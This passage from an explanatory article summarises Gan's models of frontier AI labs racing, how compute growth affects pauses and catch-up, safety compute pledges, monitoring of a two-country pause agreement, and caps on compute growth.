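| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Every number in the first row is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set how much a head start affects the odds so that racing labs would put 50% of their compute into research. The model therefore provides no evidence that a real race would last 18 months or be this dangerous. The other rows follow from these assumptions.

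Racing is faster and riskier than a common rule in all of Gan's main cases, including one where the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%. The claim that competition for the prize is the main cause is less robust. Removing that competition first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule, but removing it after making each lab count all the danger it creates closes only 39%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%.

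Restraint by a single lab helps much less than a common rule. When one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule achieves. Extra safety research also loses some of its effect because labs respond by racing harder. If every lab devotes 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their research share to the maximum of 75%, and the risk falls to 54%.

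Gan uses these results to argue that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race. The accord covers safety controls and audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed. Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from the model's design, in which labs slow down only if something changes their reward for speed or limits their research. The model can't be used to judge how well the audits themselves would work.

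### Where the racing results depend on compute growth

The common rule's 69-month takeoff is possible only because compute keeps doubling every six months. Compute grows about 2,900-fold over that period, so 0.06% of a lab's compute at the end is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research at the start. At g = 0.3, the takeoff would take about 17 years with the same research share. The labs would presumably agree on a larger share, but this form of restraint relies heavily on hardware growth that the likely limits after 2028 would rule out.

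*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tests slower growth, with compute doubling every 20 months (g = 0.42 a year). At that rate, removing competition for the prize first closes 89% of the gap instead of 91%, so the explanation for racing still holds. But the test adjusts the other parameters to keep the racing takeoff at 18 months, so it doesn't show that the race itself would look the same under slower growth.

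Another test varies the length of the full-speed takeoff while compute keeps doubling every six months. If a head start is worth the same as before, racing labs put 95% of their compute into research when the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, and 33% when it lasts 36 months. A shorter takeoff has the same total risk spread over fewer months, so labs that slow down spend longer exposed to a high monthly risk. Anything that shortens the takeoff could therefore lead labs to put more of their compute into research, although this test doesn't isolate the effect of faster compute growth.

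The model also makes fast compute growth dangerous by assuming that capability research speeds up as compute grows, while safety research depends only on its share of compute. If that share is 5%, an 18-month takeoff produces enough safety knowledge to cut the final-stage hazard to about 21% of what it would be without any. At g = 0.3, the takeoff lasts 27 months and the same share cuts the hazard to 10%. If safety research also benefited from more compute, it would gain more in the fast case, and the difference between the two cases would shrink.

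In the model, the value of a head start depends on its length in months. The lab in the takeoff table with 1.6 times its rival's compute has a lead of just under three months at fourfold growth, which gives it odds of about 1.2 to 1. At g = 0.3 its lead is six months and its odds are 1.5 to 1. By this measure, faster growth makes a hardware advantage less decisive. But customers may care more about how much better the leading AI model is than about how many months earlier it arrived. Compute grows 12% a month at fourfold growth and only 2.5% a month at g = 0.3, so each month of lead could be worth more when compute grows fast. Labs would then have a stronger reason to race.

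## What happens when development pauses but compute keeps growing?

If AI companies stop research for a year but keep installing chips, they restart with more compute and make up part of the lost time. In Gan's takeoff model, where compute doubles every six months, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final milestone by about 5 months. If compute grows more slowly, at g = 0.3 a year, the delay is about 9 months.

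### How much time a pause costs

In that model, the takeoff ends when accumulated research capacity reaches a fixed amount. A lab that pauses from date p to date p + D adds nothing to the total in between. If the takeoff would have ended at $T_0$ without the pause, it now ends at T, where

$$e^{\lambda g T} = e^{\lambda g T_0} + e^{\lambda g p}\left(e^{\lambda g D} - 1\right).$$

In the baseline, research capacity, $e^{\lambda g t}$, doubles each year and the takeoff lasts 1.5 years without a pause, so the first term on the right is $2^{1.5} = 2.83$. A one-year pause at the start (p = 0, D = 1) adds 2 − 1 = 1. The sum is 3.83, or $2^{1.94}$, so the takeoff ends after 1.94 years, or 23.2 months instead of 18. Because the lab restarts with four times the compute, it then needs 11.2 months for research that would have taken 18 without the pause.

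Gan reports the same 5.2-month delay in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The other delays in this table come from putting different growth rates and pause dates into the formula, without changing how much research the takeoff requires:

| Annual growth factor | Takeoff without a pause (months) | Delay from a 12-month pause at the start | Delay from a 12-month pause at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
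| 1 (no growth) | 31.7 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 1.35 (g = 0.3) | 26.7 | 8.8 months | 10.1 months |
| 4 (baseline) | 18.0 | 5.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 5 | 17.0 | 5.0 months | 9.5 months |

If the amount of research is adjusted so that the takeoff still lasts 18 months at g = 0.3, the delay from a pause at the start is 9.7 months instead of 8.8.

A later pause delays a lab more because less research remains for the extra compute to speed up. Even when the pause comes at the start, the first capability advances arrive a full 12 months late, and the lab catches up only gradually. A rival could overtake it in the meantime.

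In a race to accumulate compute, an early pause causes very little delay. If the milestone requires 100 years of computation at today's rate and g = 0.3, pausing for the first year delays it by two weeks, because developers do so little of the required computation that early. A one-year pause starting in year ten delays it by eight months.

That calculation leaves out algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, but the pause stops that too. Compute keeps growing, but a year of algorithmic progress is lost, so the two-week delay becomes more than nine months. In general, an early pause delays AI by roughly a fraction a/(g + a) of the pause's length, where a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. That fraction is 79% at g = 0.3 and 41% when compute grows fivefold a year. A pause on large training runs that lets researchers keep improving algorithms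 would therefore delay AI much less than a pause on all research.

### Restarting without catching up

It isn't obvious whether a faster restart makes AI more dangerous. In Gan's extreme case, where safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the 75% probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab then spends less time operating each of its later, more dangerous models. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab spends the year operating a model that is already dangerous.

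This result assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. If rapid advances are more dangerous, catching up could add risk, which is the concern behind the term "compute overhang." The AI Futures Project, for example, has warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

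A regulator can prevent the lab from catching up by limiting its research compute after the pause. If the lab used a share $x_0$ of its compute for research before the pause, then after a pause of D years it needs only a share $x_0 e^{-gD}$ to follow its original path:

$$x_0 e^{-gD}\,c(D + u) = x_0\,c(u),$$

where u is the time since the restart. In the baseline, compute quadruples during a one-year pause, so the lab's research share falls from 50% to 12.5%. Every milestone then arrives exactly 12 months late, including the last. At g = 0.3, the new share is 37%.

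The limit also frees compute for other uses. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan has the lab put all its compute into safety research for a year, then 12.5% into capability research and the rest into safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed. But customers receive no service for 30 months.

A less drastic version spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then gives 21% of compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The remaining risk is 8% at the assumed productivity. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service, compared with 13% in the stricter version. These losses look small mainly because compute keeps growing, so most of the five-year value comes after the takeoff. Over the first two years, customers lose about half the value of the service even in the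 less drastic version.

Slower compute growth makes this kind of policy less attractive. At g = 0.3, a lab that followed its old path a year late would have 63% of its compute left for safety and customers, instead of 87.5%.

A limit on the research share is also easier to escape than a limit on the amount of research compute. A lab restricted to using 12.5% of its compute for research could buy more chips until that share restored its old speed. Gan's model rules this out by taking total compute as given. A regulator could instead limit research compute in FLOP, but would still have to distinguish capability research from safety research, which is harder than distinguishing training from inference.

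### What a fixed percentage for safety buys

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, total compute doubles every six months. Gan notes that if a lab always uses 5% of its compute for safety research, the amount it uses for safety also doubles every six months.

As in Gan's racing model, however, safety knowledge depends on the percentage of compute devoted to safety, not the amount. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share from 5% to 100% speeds up learning only 2.7 times. Ignoring the amount of compute is a cautious assumption, since safety researchers also run experiments and would presumably learn more with more chips. If part of safety research does scale with the amount, a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 68 percentage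 points instead of 55.

The wording of a pledge matters a great deal when compute grows quickly. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured to date on controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. If this meant a fifth of its capacity at the end of 2023 (it may have included chips on order), the same amount of compute was only 1.2% of the total by the end of 2025, because OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold in those two years. A pledge of 20% of each year's compute would have grown with the company.

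A constant percentage probably isn't the best schedule either. Gan finds that a lab should do more of its safety research early, relative to the compute it gives customers at the time. Early knowledge protects every later model. Also, as total compute grows, a percentage point of it serves more customers but never produces more safety knowledge in this model. Moving a point from customers to safety research therefore affects the fewest customers early on. The ratio of the safety share to the customer share should fall by at least 10% a month in the baseline and at least 2% a month at g = 0.3. If safety research improved with the square root of total compute, compute growth would no longer be a reason to do it early.

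The paper's main question is whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models, whereas taking it from customers causes no delay. In the baseline, if customers could use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after the takeoff, they lose less by giving up compute than by waiting for better models. If they give up 11.5% of the value of their service during the takeoff, and the lab does more of the safety research early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without any delay.

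### When two countries pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies the same mechanism to a pause by two rival countries. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, so the follower stays six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly restarted its program on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it restarted after two years, it would need only 5.7 months. By then it would have 16 times as much compute, so its own research would run four times as fast, while the leader's AI would be no better than before.

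The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a secret program and respond. Gan calculates how long an agreement could survive this, using a simple game with these assumptions:

- A country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time.
- If monitoring exposes a secret program in time, the other country restarts immediately and both get the racing payoff of 1.0.
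- Better monitoring costs more. Each additional 0.01 in the monthly rate of detection costs each country 0.27.
- The follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret program by the leader.
- The planned pause lasts 36 months, and compute doubles every six months throughout.

Let m be the monthly rate of detection and w the number of months available for a response. The chance that a secret program escapes detection for that long is $e^{-mw}$. A country has no reason to cheat if

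$$2.5 \geq 1.0 + (3.2 - 1.0)\,e^{-mw},$$

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. This is a 32% chance of detection in time, so monitoring can deter cheating without being very reliable. The agreement gains each country 1.5 over racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At 27 per unit of m, they can afford a rate of 0.0556 a month. The shortest workable response time is therefore 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months.

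| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement, so they would prefer to race. Other assumptions move the date considerably:

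| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research while they pause | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's secret program also speeds up as compute grows | 12.4 |

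If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts for almost the whole pause, because after month 31.8 the follower can no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

Equal safety research makes the agreement more valuable. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it matched the leader's safety research, the risk of catastrophe under the agreement would fall by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the 10% risk in the game, which lowers it to 6.8%. The payoff from cooperation then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, cheating becomes less tempting, and each country will spend more on monitoring. The shortest workable response time falls to 5.4 months. The agreement still lasts longer than in the original example as long as verifying the safety work adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

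The follower's catch-up time shrinks much more slowly at g = 0.3. With the follower's other parameters unchanged, the catch-up time starts at about 14 months and is still about 12 months after two years (both figures calculated from the model). Cooperation would then hold for the whole 36 months. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the catch-up time wouldn't shrink at all, but inspectors would have to verify chip numbers as well as research. Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for a US–Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, already calls for inspectors to count chips.

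The date of 18.9 months depends on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration, so it isn't a forecast. The game also treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as the winner. In the underlying takeoff model, though, the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first, at month 39.6. Treating the follower as the winner therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use.

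The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. The chance of catastrophe if both countries race is 80% in the takeoff model but 40% in the game. With the takeoff model's risks, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. Cooperation would hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made racing less dangerous, to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff by one country carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement would be worth so little that it would fail almost immediately. The finding that response time shrinks as compute grows is much more robust than any of these dates.

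### Capping the growth rate

Governments could also limit how fast compute grows, instead of pausing development while chips accumulate. A 2023 proposal would have capped the growth of AI training compute at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 1.58, or a doubling every 18 months (g = 0.46). At that rate, accumulated compute would take 8.4 years to reach the threshold of 100 years of today's flow, compared with 3.2 years if compute grew fivefold annually.

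One objection is that capping the growth of training compute at or below the pace of hardware progress would leave a permanent overhang. AI developers couldn't take a larger share of the world's compute, so plenty would remain outside AI training, and someone who broke the rules could use it to quickly build a much more capable system. On this view, the cap should let training compute grow slightly faster than hardware improves, so that the gap closes gradually.

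The proposed cap satisfies that condition if hardware follows Moore's law, a doubling every two years. It's also slightly above both of Epoch AI's estimates for chip performance per dollar. But the overhang would shrink slowly. If spending stayed constant and performance per dollar grew 1.35-fold a year, developers would need about 14 years to use up a tenfold overhang.

If spending keeps rising, the gap between installed compute and training compute widens instead. If installed compute grew 2.6-fold a year and training compute were capped at 1.58-fold a year, the ratio of installed to training compute would rise 12-fold in five years. AI that helps design and manufacture chips could widen the gap further.

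Supporters of a strict cap replied that an overhang may be the lesser problem. They argued that transformative AI might not need much more compute than developers already have, especially with better algorithms, so letting growth continue could leave very little time to make it safe. Stopping rule-breakers from exploiting spare capacity might be easier than solving alignment that quickly. This is plausible for the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips, but better algorithms would let a rule-breaker do more with fewer chips each year.

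### Would companies keep buying chips?

All these results depend on chip purchases continuing while frontier development stops. If purchases stopped too, and no chips were on order, a 12-month pause in the takeoff model would cause a full 12-month delay, and a follower's catch-up time wouldn't shrink.

The main reason to expect purchases to continue is inference, since customers would still want to use existing models and many businesses have barely started using them. Gan cites a 2026 filing in which Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, and that it can move chips between research and serving customers. The rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 also suggests that customers wanted more capacity than they could get. In addition, Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, so it couldn't cut back quickly.

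Most AI chips are outside the leading labs. OpenAI and Anthropic together used at most a fifth of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if three-quarters of that went to research, a halt at both companies would free at most 15% of the world's total. At current growth, the industry adds that much in about two months. A halt that included Google, Meta and xAI would free more.

The case against is stronger for the labs themselves. Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. If all of that compute became available, the company could serve 3.7 times as much paid demand without buying more chips. Even if demand tripled every year, the extra capacity would last about 14 months. It would probably run out sooner, since some of the 73% pays for uses that would continue during a pause, such as safety research. Some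 of the chips might also be poorly suited to inference, and Anthropic warns in its filing that it could be left with infrastructure that doesn't fit its needs.

Investors also pay for chips because they expect better models to earn more. A pause would remove part of that expected revenue, and a pause with no end date would remove more. Companies that finance data centers with debt might then struggle to borrow. But if companies expected the pause to end on a fixed date, they might buy extra chips to be ready when development resumed.

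The length of the pause therefore matters a lot. In a one-year pause, existing orders would probably keep compute growing for most of the year, so a lab would recover several months, if not the full seven in Gan's baseline. In a five-year pause, as in Plan A, most of the new chips would come from orders placed after the pause began. Compute growth would then depend mostly on how much customers would pay for models that had stopped improving.
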